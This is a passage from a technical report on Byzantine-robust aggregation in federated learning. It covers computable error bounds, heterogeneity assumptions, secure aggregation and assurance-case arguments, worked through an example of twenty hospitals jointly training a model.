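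so $U(R)$ is already a limit on the squared error. This holds for any aggregation rule, including the plain mean. With few clients, the server can even compute the average of every possible honest group and find the one farthest from $R$. For twenty clients and $\hat f = 4$ there are 4,845 groups of sixteen, which a computer can check easily. For a hundred clients and $\hat f = 20$ there are more than $10^{20}$.

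The next table compares the three methods. Of the sixteen honest clients, eight send 0.9 and eight send 1.1, so the honest mean is 1. The four malicious clients all send the value in the first column, and the server uses the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 4$. For the κ column, the server has chosen the best $c$.

| Malicious value | True squared error | Limit using κ | Limit from $U(R)$ | Limit from all groups |
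|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 4,904 | 2,449 | 612 |

A step of size $1/L$ is certain to lower the honest loss if the aggregate is more than twice as long as the largest error these limits allow, because the honest gradient must then be longer than the error. In the first row, all three limits are low enough to guarantee this. In the second row, the aggregate has length 1.03, so the limit on the squared error has to be below 0.27. The limit using κ is too high, but the other two are low enough. In the third row, all three are too high, although the actual error is tiny.

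For large models, it helps to look at the variance in one direction at a time. Let λ be the variance of all $n$ updates in the direction in which they vary most. If removing up to $\hat f$ clients moves the average by a distance δ, those clients' own average must lie at least $(n-\hat f)\,\delta/\hat f$ away on the opposite side. Such a separation implies a variance of at least $(n-\hat f)\,\delta^2/\hat f$ in that direction. The plain mean $\bar g$ therefore satisfies

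$$\lVert\bar g-\bar g_\mathcal{H}\rVert^2 \le \frac{\hat f}{n-\hat f}\,\lambda .$$

For a different rule, the server adds the distance between its aggregate and the plain mean to the square root of this limit.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the updates of twenty clients vary independently in each parameter with a standard deviation of 0.01. The total variance is about 95, so the limit using κ on the trimmed mean's squared error is about 250. But the variance is spread almost evenly over nineteen directions, so λ is only about 5, and the plain mean's squared error is at most about 1.25, whichever four clients are malicious.

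Robust mean estimation, the branch of statistics for averaging contaminated data, relies on the same relation. Its filtering algorithms discard points until no direction has an unusually large variance. They may also discard honest points, so their guarantees need an assumption about how widely honest points spread.

### From single rounds to a training run

The limits for single rounds can replace the heterogeneity premise in the convergence theorem. Let $E_t$ be the server's limit on the length of the error in round $t$, from whichever method gives the lowest value. If honest clients send full gradients and the step size is $1/L$, then $E_t^2$ can replace the squared error in the earlier inequality for one step. Adding this up over $T$ rounds gives

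$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}E_t^2+\frac{2L\,(\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}.$$

Here, the first term on the right is an average of numbers the server has calculated at the models it sent out. In the original theorem, that term was $\kappa G^2$, and the bound $G$ had to hold at every possible model.

The second term contains the smoothness constant and the initial honest loss, which the server cannot learn from the updates, but for some models a designer can bound both in advance. One example is softmax regression with ten classes, where the honest clients' code scales every feature vector to a length of at most 1. The honest loss is then smooth with $L = 1/2$. If all parameters start at zero, the model gives each class a probability of one tenth, so the initial loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ whatever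 the data. Since this loss is never negative, the second term is at most $2.30/T$, or 0.0023 after 1,000 rounds. Deep networks usually have no comparable bound on $L$.

Toso and colleagues use a closely related quantity, κ times the honest clients' gradient variance averaged over the models reached during training. They derive its size from a statistical model of regression data, so they can predict the error before training starts if the data fit that model. The server's calculation gives a result only after training, but it relies on an assumption about the number of malicious clients instead of assumptions about the data.

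A server that wants to assess only the models it has already visited doesn't need smoothness at all. Since honest clients send full gradients, their average is the honest gradient itself, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{H}(w_t)\rVert \le \lVert R_t\rVert+E_t .$$

The server can compute the right-hand side in every round and return the model with the lowest value. The algorithm of Allouah and colleagues instead returns the model with the shortest aggregate, but the aggregate's length can be misleading. In the earlier example, nine honest workers send 1, while seven honest and four malicious workers send 0. The median is 0, the shortest possible aggregate. Checking every group of sixteen updates shows that the honest gradient could be as large as 0.5625, which is its true value.

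The bound on the average over rounds can still be lower than this one, because malicious clients can keep the norm of the aggregate large at models where the norm of the honest gradient is small. But the bound on the average applies to the whole run, not to a particular model.

Both bounds cover only past rounds. Clients that have behaved well for 1,000 rounds can still attack in the next one. If training stops and the server returns a model it has assessed, later attacks cannot change the honest gradient at that model. The result then remains valid for the data the clients trained on, but not for new data.

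Like the original theorem, the averaged bound requires the same clients to be honest throughout and all of them to reply in every round. Toso and colleagues leave malicious groups that change over time to future work.

### When the limit becomes too large to use

Malicious clients can raise the limit without bound, as the value of 100 in the table illustrates. The server cannot leave out the four extreme values, because those might be honest and the malicious clients might be among the other sixteen. But malicious clients cannot push the limit below the honest variance or the true error, because the calculation allows for every possible honest group.

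Attackers therefore face a trade-off. If they stay close to the honest updates, the limit stays low and the damage is small. If they send extreme values, the server loses its assurance for that round. A robust rule is still useful against extreme values, since the trimmed mean's true squared error in the table stays at 0.001, while the plain mean's would be 392.

A limit on the length of honest updates reduces this problem. In the softmax example, no honest gradient can be longer than $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Any client that sends a longer update has either malfunctioned or cheated, so the server can discard that update and lower both $n$ and $\hat f$ by one. If one client in a hundred is malicious and the server chooses a point $c$ whose length is also at most $\sqrt2$, that client can add at most 0.08 to the variance limit. But four malicious clients out of twenty could add as much as 2,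 which is already the largest squared length an honest gradient can have, so the variance limit would be finite but uninformative.

Honest clients with unusual data can have the same effect. Suppose all twenty clients are honest, and sixteen send 0 and four send 5. The honest gradient is 1, while the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 4$ is 0. The server calculates that the honest gradient could be as large as 1.25. This limit is close to the true value, but it doesn't support the claim that the model is nearly stationary. If the four clients that sent 5 were malicious, the honest gradient would be 0 and the server would calculate the same limit.

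A high limit therefore means that the server cannot verify the round, but it does not show why. Excluding the clients with the most extreme updates just to lower the limit would be a mistake. In the last example, this would remove the four clients whose data the model has not yet learned.

### When the server sees only the sum

All these calculations require the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. If the server learns only that ten updates add up to 15, they could be seven zeros and three fives, with a variance of 5.25, or ten values of 1.5, with a variance of 0. *SAFEFL* (Gehlhar, Marx et al., 2023) describes this as a conflict between two defences, because robust rules examine each client's update and secure aggregation prevents anyone from doing so.

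If each client also submitted the squared length of its update through secure aggregation, and all the reports were truthful, the server could use the two sums to calculate the variance $V_{\text{all}}$ of all the updates. The honest variance is at most $\frac{n}{n-\hat f}V_{\text{all}}$, or 7.5 in the ten-client example. But a malicious client could report a large negative number, which would push the calculated variance below the true value, and the server's limit could then fall below the honest variance. To prevent this, each client would have to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the reported length belongs to the update it sent without revealing the update.

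Multi-party computation is another way to avoid the conflict. Each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends them to two or more servers, which compute the aggregate together without any of them seeing an update. Gehlhar and colleagues measured the overhead for plain averaging and for FLTrust, a rule that weights updates by their similarity to one computed on a small trusted dataset. They trained a linear classifier of human activities with 30 clients for 50 rounds, with the servers on a fast local network.

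| Servers | Assumption about the servers | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Most are honest, and all follow the protocol | 0.98 GB, 0.12 hours | 16.25 GB, 0.27 hours |
| 3 | Most are honest, but one may cheat | 3.87 GB, 0.33 hours | 62.5 GB, 0.49 hours |
| 2 | Either one may cheat | 1,216 GB, 3.6 hours | 19,087 GB, 8.3 hours |

FLTrust compares every update with a single reference vector. Calculating $U(c)$ takes a similar amount of work, so the resources FLTrust uses are a rough guide to what it would require. A group of hospitals would probably have the resources for the first two arrangements if the model were small. The servers could then publish only the aggregate and the limit on its error. Anyone relying on that limit would have to trust the assumption about the servers as well as the assumed maximum number of malicious clients.

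### What a sample can show about variance

The limits above concern updates that the server has already received, so they involve no statistical inference. If clients compute gradients on random batches, the server must also estimate how far the average of the honest updates is from the true honest gradient. This gap depends on examples that the batches did not include. In the experiment by El Mhamdi and colleagues, the noise in one client's update was larger than the gradient even with batches of 256 examples, so the server can't ignore this noise.

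Honest clients could help by splitting each batch in half and sending the gradient of each half. A quarter of the squared distance between the two gradients is, on average, the noise variance of their mean. This estimates the variance but doesn't give an upper bound, which matters when some examples have extreme gradients.

Suppose an example's gradient is almost always 0.1 or −0.1, but is 1,000 for one example in 100,000. The variance is about 10. A random sample of 5,000 examples has a 95% chance of missing the extreme value, and the sample variance is then about 0.01. For any sample size and any finite upper limit that a method reports for the variance, an extreme value can be rare enough for the sample to miss and large enough to push the true variance above the limit. A method that is right 95% of the time for every distribution with finite variance would therefore have to report an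 infinite limit at least 95% of the time, even on harmless data.

In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage published the classic result of this kind, showing that no useful confidence interval for a mean can be valid for all distributions with a finite mean. In 1988 David Donoho described a similar limit for other quantities, which can be bounded from only one side. For instance, data can show with confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three.

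A variance bound can be refuted without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The usual sample variance is never negative and on average equals the true variance, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds twenty times the true variance at most 5% of the time. If the claimed bound is 2 and an independent sample gives a variance of 41, the claim is rejected at the 5% level. This test is crude, and a bound that is too small by a factor of five would often pass it.

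To confirm an upper bound, a designer needs an assumption about the tails of the distribution, meaning how often extreme values occur. The designer can enforce one by having the honest clients' code shorten every example's gradient to a maximum length $C$. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a sample of $N$ such gradients has an average squared length of $A$, then with 95% confidence the variance is at most

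$$A + C^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}} .$$

With 5,000 examples, the added term is 0.017 for $C = 1$ and about 17,000 for $C = 1{,}000$. A small $C$ gives a useful limit, but shortening the gradients biases them, so the guarantee then applies to a different training procedure.

### Estimating G and B along a line

The constants $G$ and $B$ are harder to estimate than a variance at one model, because they have to cover every model. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues needed values for a logistic regression on MNIST in which each of ten honest clients held a single digit. They call their method a first heuristic and acknowledge that exact values would require exploring the whole parameter space. The method works as follows:

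1. They train the model without malicious clients to obtain a solution $\theta_\star$.
2. They choose a second point, meant to be far away, whose coordinates are all 10,000.
3. At 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two, they compute the variance of the honest gradients and the squared length of the honest average.
4. For the uniform bound, they take the largest of the 101 variances as $G^2$.
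5. For the looser bound, they try 100 values of $B^2$ and find the smallest $G^2$ that satisfies the inequality at all 101 points. They keep the pair that gives the lowest error bound.

The method requires knowing which clients are honest, so a server cannot apply it directly to a live run. Even in a laboratory, its results tend to be optimistic. The largest variance at 101 points cannot exceed the largest variance anywhere, so the estimate of $G^2$ for a given $B^2$ is at most the true value and may be far below it. Choosing the pair with the lowest error bound then favours pairs whose $G^2$ is severely underestimated.

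Gradients measured only along a line can miss large differences between clients. Suppose that a model has two parameters, one client's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$, and the other client's loss is always zero. If training ends at (0, 0) and the distant point is (10,000, 10,000), the two parameters are equal everywhere on the line. Both gradients are therefore zero at all 101 points, and the heuristic gives $G = 0$ and $B = 0$. At (100, 0), off the line, the variance of the gradients is 5,000.

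The distant point may not have been very far away in the MNIST experiment either. Allouah and colleagues give it 784 coordinates, one per pixel, but a standard ten-class model has 784 weights for each class. If the same 784 weights were used for every class, all ten classes would have equal scores, and the model would predict the same as one with all weights at zero. The line would then run from a trained model to an uninformative one, without reaching any confidently wrong models.

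The heuristic also cannot show that the premise is false. One of the 101 points always has the largest variance, so the method always returns a finite $G$. In the two-client regression for which no finite $G$ exists, a line from 0 to 10,000 would give $G^2 = 25$ million. The search also assumes that the malicious fraction is below the breakdown point, because it considers only values of $B^2$ for which this holds.

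The estimates still serve the purpose for which Allouah and colleagues used them, which was to compare two error bounds on the same problem. They found that the bound based on $G$ alone was far larger. But the estimates would be weak evidence that a particular system meets the premise.

For this kind of model, a proof gives a valid constant. A softmax gradient is never longer than $\sqrt2$ times the length of the feature vector, so $G^2$ is at most twice the largest squared feature length. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, this gives $G^2 \le 1{,}568$. This bound is probably too large to be of much use, but it holds for every possible model, not only the ones tested.

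### Pilot runs with vetted clients

In a pilot run with clients it has vetted, the operator knows that every client is honest, so it can compute the exact variance of honest clients' full gradients at every model that training visits. These models are more relevant than points on an arbitrary line. The operator can also have some vetted clients simulate an attack and record how much the others' gradients vary at the models the attack produces. A more thorough pilot would search for models at which the honest clients' gradients differ most.

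Such a search improves the chance of refuting a proposed value of $G$, but it cannot confirm one. If the designer also has a bound on the smoothness of each client's loss, the measurements can be extended to models near each tested one, because the bound limits how fast the gradients change.

The choice of clients also matters. Suppose 5% of a large population of hospitals have an unusual scanner, and their gradients differ from the other hospitals' by 10. These hospitals add 4.75 to the population variance, but a random pilot group of twenty has a 36% chance of including none of them and missing all of that added variance. Hospitals that volunteer for vetting may also be better organised and more alike than the rest. In a small consortium, the operator may be able to include every member, which avoids the sampling problem until a member's data change.

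A pilot is therefore better than the line heuristic, but its results are most useful for planning. Suppose that in a pilot with twenty hospitals, the limit for $\hat f = 4$ is usually larger than the aggregate itself. The operator then knows before deployment that, if the live data are similar, the server will rarely be able to verify its steps. If the limit is usually small, the live server can recalculate it every round from the updates it receives. That calculation does not require the live data to resemble the pilot's, but it still depends on $\hat f$, which neither the pilot nor the live updates can establish.

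## Which premises an assurance argument can support

Neither a pilot nor the live updates can establish how many clients are malicious. An assurance argument therefore needs other evidence for that number, and its conclusion can't be stronger than that evidence.

### The argument written out

Suppose the top claim is that malicious clients cannot keep the released model far from a stationary point of the honest loss. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues implies this if its premises hold, so the rest of the argument must show that they hold for the actual system.

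The table lists seven sub-claims. Heterogeneity has two rows because the server can assess it at the models already visited, but a future training run will visit others. Malicious clients have two rows because the theorem's limit on their number applies to each round, while identity checks and contracts apply to the whole client population. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

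| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What the evidence presupposes | Main defeater | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server runs the stated rule with the stated settings | Code review, recomputation of logged rounds | The reviewed code is the code that runs | An attacker controls the server | Enforced |
| The honest loss is smooth with constant $L$ | A proof for this type of model, client code that limits feature length | Honest clients run that code | Deep networks usually have no known $L$ | Enforced for some simple models, otherwise assumed |
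| Sampling noise is zero or small | Client code that computes full gradients | Honest clients have enough computing power | An honest client runs outdated code | Enforced |
| Honest gradients were similar enough at the models visited so far | The server's limit on each round's error | At most $\hat f$ malicious clients, visible individual updates | The limit is too large to support the claim | Measured, given $\hat f$ |
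| Honest gradients will be similar enough in future retraining | Pilots and earlier runs | Future data and models resemble past ones | A client's data change, or a new client joins | Assumed |
| At most $\hat f$ clients are malicious in each round | A sampling calculation | A known malicious share of the population, equal availability | Malicious clients stay online longer | Assumed, because it depends on the population |
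| The population contains no more malicious clients than stated | Identity checks, contracts, attestation, audits | Compromised clients would fail these checks | One supplier has access to too many clients | Assumed |

The row marked "measured" also rests on an assumption, because the server's calculation gives no warning if more than $\hat f$ clients are malicious.

The sub-claim about the server is easy to overlook because the theorems assume an honest server. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, notes that a compromised server could change the clients' weights, send different models to different clients, or collude with malicious clients. If clients sign their updates and the server keeps them, an auditor can recompute any round.

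### How assurance methods treat assumptions and defeaters

Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021), an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument below that claim, so the author states it only once. The assumption that at most four of the twenty hospitals are malicious therefore belongs at the top, because the aggregation rule's setting and the error limits both depend on it. The notation uses a separate symbol, a hollow diamond, for a claim the author has deliberately left undeveloped.

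A reviewer can challenge any element of the argument or the link between two elements. The working group warns that people often challenge the evidence when the evidence is valid and the inference from it is at fault. For example, a pilot run's measurement of the variance may be correct, but the inference from the pilot to next year's training run is open to doubt.

If the evidence for a claim is missing, the working group advises the author to reword the claim to match what the available evidence supports. The author then has to revisit every higher claim that depends on it, which may weaken the top claim too.

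*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents a stricter method, in which the sub-claims in every step should imply the claim above them, as in a proof. A "side claim" states any extra condition that the step needs. In one example, an analyst uses a theory of statistical testing to infer a system's reliability from a test report, and a reviewer asks whether the theory's assumptions hold. The analyst responds by splitting the step in two. The first step concludes only that the system passed a number of tests. The second applies the theory to infer reliability, with a side claim that the theory is valid and correctly applied.

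The same distinction applies to a robustness theorem. A log file can show that the server calculated a limit of 0.05 in round 900. Concluding that the honest gradient was at most 0.05 in that round also requires the side claim that at most $\hat f$ clients were malicious and the others sent full gradients. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as the difference between "something measured" and "something useful".

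They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that returned from combat and found the fewest, per square foot, in the engines. Because the counts covered only planes that had survived, this suggested that planes hit in the engine did not come back. Someone who overlooked this could have concluded that the armour should go elsewhere. A pilot project among hospitals that volunteered for vetting has a similar weakness, because it leaves out those that did not volunteer.

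Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant to the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. A pilot that includes too few hospitals gives rise to an undercutting defeater, while a measured variance above the assumed $G^2$ is a rebutting one. The Goal Structuring Notation standard defines the two terms slightly differently, so anyone who uses them in an assurance argument should state which definitions they follow.

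Assurance 2.0 lets authors leave doubts in an assurance case if they have searched for doubts and have examined and consciously accepted those that remain. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, which leaves the risk that more will occur. Robust aggregation leaves the same kind of risk when it assumes a maximum number of Byzantine participants. AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, also asks operators to monitor their main assumptions about the system and its environment during operation.

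Bloomfield and Rushby's conservative rule for quantifying the remaining doubt is that the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its sub-claims. If the doubt is 1% for the server's code, 1% for the clients' code and 10% for the number of malicious clients, the total is at most 12%. Removing all doubt about the code would reduce this only to 10%. The comparison helps to show where more evidence would be worth having, but the total means little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such figures only for comparison.

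No complete assurance case for a federated learning system appears to have been published. The closest work concerns the records such a case would need. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* emphasises evidence that outsiders can verify about who acted, what changed and when, and lists the shortage of verification tools as an open problem in the field.

### Outside evidence for the number of malicious clients

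To judge a piece of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, which comes from wartime codebreaking, is

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)},$$

where $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. Suppose the claim is that at most four of twenty hospitals are malicious, and the evidence is that all the updates in 1,000 rounds looked normal. Attackers who are waiting for a better moment would produce the same record. Both probabilities are then close to 1, the measure is close to 0, and the record is worth almost nothing as evidence for the claim.

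Counting successful rounds does not help either. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a rule of thumb that, with no other information, a system that has run for $n$ hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another $n$ hours. This rule does not apply to attacks, because attackers can choose when to strike.

Several kinds of outside evidence are more useful, though each is incomplete. Identity checks stop one attacker from registering as several hospitals but cannot show that a genuine hospital's computers are secure. Contracts deter insiders more than intruders. With remote attestation, a chip in the client's computer signs a report of the running software, which can show that the client runs the approved code. The client could still run that code on false records, so reliable attestation would limit attackers to poisoning data, and the plain mean can do better than robust rules against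 such attacks.

The network can also limit how many hospitals a single break-in can reach. Suppose five software suppliers each serve four of the twenty hospitals, and attackers can get in only through a supplier. Breaching one supplier gives them four hospitals, which a rule with $\hat f = 4$ tolerates. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being breached, the chance of two or more breaches is 2.3%. An auditor can check from purchasing records that no supplier serves more than four hospitals, but the 5% and the independence remain assumptions.

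Random audits can provide evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false. When a hospital sends a full gradient, an auditor can recompute it from the hospital's stored data and trace a sample of the records back to patients. Suppose that an audit always exposes a malicious hospital. If five or more of the twenty hospitals were malicious, audits of nine hospitals chosen at random would all be clean at most 3% of the time. If none were malicious, all nine audits would be clean, so this result is at least 33 times as likely with no malicious hospitals as with five or more.

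Such audits are a poor way to tell whether four hospitals are malicious or five. If exactly four were malicious, there would still be a 7% chance that all nine audits came back clean. But nine clean audits make a large number of malicious hospitals much less plausible.

### Twenty hospitals with very different patients

Suppose twenty hospitals train a logistic regression, a simple model for yes-or-no questions, to predict which patients will need intensive care. Some treat children and others mostly elderly people. All twenty send a full gradient in every round, and the server uses the trimmed mean with $\hat f = 4$. The training loss includes a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the parameter vector. The hospitals want to claim that the honest loss of the released model, including the penalty, is at most 0.01 above its minimum.

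Many of the sub-claims hold. Code review can support the claim about the server, and full gradients have no sampling noise. If the honest clients' code scales each patient's features to length at most 1, the loss is smooth with $L = 0.35$. The penalty makes it strongly convex with $\mu = 0.1$, so if the honest gradient has length $g$, the honest loss is at most $g^2/(2\mu) = 5g^2$ above its minimum. Every hospital replies in every round, so each round includes all the malicious clients in the network.

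The network wants to guarantee the result before training starts. It runs a pilot in which auditors have vetted all twenty hospitals. At the starting model, ten hospitals have a gradient of 0.4 in one parameter and the other ten have 0. The gradients in all other parameters are zero. The average is 0.2, so the starting loss is at most 0.2 above its minimum. The variance is 0.04, so $G^2$ must be at least 0.04.

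With the trimmed mean's coefficient of 2.67, the permitted squared error in each round is then at least 0.107. Even after unlimited training, the bound allows the loss to end up 0.53 above its minimum, which is higher than the starting model's loss. Allowing a positive $B$ makes the bound larger, because κ is above 1. The advance guarantee therefore fails because of heterogeneity, however good the evidence about malicious clients is.

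The network can also train first and assess the result. Suppose that, at the final model, fourteen hospitals send 0, three send 0.3 and three send −0.3, again in one parameter. The trimmed mean is 0, so training stops. If all the hospitals are honest, their average gradient is also 0 and the model is optimal. But the three that sent −0.3 could be malicious, along with one that sent 0. The honest hospitals' average gradient would then be 0.9/16, or 0.056. The network can therefore claim only that the loss is within 0.016 of its minimum, which misses the target of 0.01.

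The network can now weaken its claim in two ways. It can keep $\hat f = 4$ and claim 0.016, or it can keep the target of 0.01 and assume that at most two hospitals are malicious, which gives a limit of 0.0056 but requires stronger evidence from outside the updates. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar tradeoff in safety engineering, where someone who is 90% confident that a system meets a demanding safety level might be 99% confident that it meets a lower one. If the network doubts its evidence about $f$, the looser limit of 0.016 on the loss is safer.

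The argument can still support the claim that the released model's honest loss is at most 0.016 above its minimum on the data used, provided that at most four of the twenty hospitals were malicious in the assessed round and the others sent full gradients. This claim does not cover backdoors or the loss at any single hospital.

The premise that at most four hospitals are malicious is weaker here than in the original theorem. It has to hold only in the assessed round, because the limit uses only that round's updates, so the network can concentrate its audits on that round. The network also needs a reply from every hospital only in that round, as long as it does not rely on the convergence theorem for anything else.

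If the hospitals retrain every three months on new patients, they cannot infer from this quarter's updates that the next model will also stay within 0.016. The network can instead adopt a release rule under which the server calculates the limit for each new model and releases the model only if the limit is at most 0.016. The claim about released models then requires no assumption about future heterogeneity, although it still depends on $\hat f$.

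However, the network may then be unable to release a new model. Suppose that sixteen hospitals send 0 and four send 1, the longest gradient the scaled features allow. The limit rises to 0.31 and the hospitals have to keep the old model. Four malicious hospitals, or four honest ones with unusual patients, could cause this every quarter. If patients would suffer from an outdated model, the network needs a separate argument that it can update the model in time.

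### Three uses of the theorems

The most ambitious use of a theorem is to prove robustness before training. This can work when clients are very similar. If the honest gradients in the hospital example had a standard deviation of at most 0.02 at every model, instead of 0.2 at the starting model, the guaranteed loss after long training would fall from 0.53 to 0.0053 above the minimum. A company that shuffles one dataset and spreads it across its own machines may achieve such similarity, and it may have better evidence about $f$ because it can inspect the machines. A network of hospitals with very different patients can't use the theorem this way.

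The theorems can also support a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the conclusion changes with the assumptions. The next table gives the limit on excess loss for the hospitals' final updates and for a case in which the six unusual hospitals differ twice as much from the rest.

| Assumed maximum | Unusual hospitals send ±0.3 | Unusual hospitals send ±0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0050 |
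| 2 | 0.0056 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

This analysis remains valid under strong heterogeneity, because the table accounts for it with a larger limit. Readers who disagree about the number of malicious hospitals can each use the row for the number they believe. In the first case, the target of 0.01 holds for up to two malicious hospitals, and in the second for only one. The table does not give the probability of any row, and a row does not apply if more hospitals are malicious than it assumes.

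To plan before training, the designer can make a similar table using the theorem's formula and the variance measured in a pilot, but its entries are only forecasts. In the hospital example, the network could have seen from such a table that the trimmed mean's proven guarantee was too weak for the network's target.

The least demanding way to use the theorems is as design guidance, which the designer then checks with attack tests. The theorems support using full gradients or large batches, choosing a trimmed mean over Krum when malicious clients are rare, and sampling more clients in each round. In Goal Structuring Notation, a theorem used this way can appear as a "justification", an element that explains a choice without changing what the argument claims. The tests then support the claim itself, which might be that the system withstood five named attacks on data from these hospitals.

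A false premise can still be useful in an assurance argument. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". *Understanding* (2026) connects her philosophy with Assurance 2.0 and suggests that side claims and confidence assessments can justify these assumptions. For example, no hospital network has exactly the same heterogeneity at every model, but the formula $\kappa G^2$ still gives the designer a good reason to reduce the differences between clients.

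The aircraft-engine study by Mitra and colleagues gives evidence about Krum with four airlines, a case that Krum's theorem does not cover when one airline is malicious. The study also tested ways of handling the differences between honest airlines. Sharing most of the network while each airline trained its own output layers closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between separate training and training on pooled data. Keeping each airline's model close to the shared one closed about 21%, and reweighting the airlines on the server closed about 10%.

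But separate output layers gave no protection against the backdoor when the server used plain averaging. Since accuracy on normal data did not reveal the backdoor, Mitra and colleagues conclude that a test must measure the attack's success directly.

Strong heterogeneity makes attack tests harder to interpret because the result can depend on which clients act as attackers. If the test attackers are all ordinary hospitals, the honest group keeps all its children's hospitals. In a real attack, most of the children's hospitals might be compromised, leaving few honest updates trained on young patients' data. A useful test programme would therefore vary which clients attack, and include cases that remove the rarest data from the honest group.

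Even a thorough test programme cannot cover every attack. NIST's 2025 taxonomy notes that motivated attackers can bypass robust aggregation by including the defence's conditions in the optimisation that generates their updates. It adds that gradient clipping and differential privacy can reduce the damage somewhat, but usually also reduce accuracy. The network should therefore let its testers see the aggregation rule and its settings, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the rule or admits a hospital with different patients.
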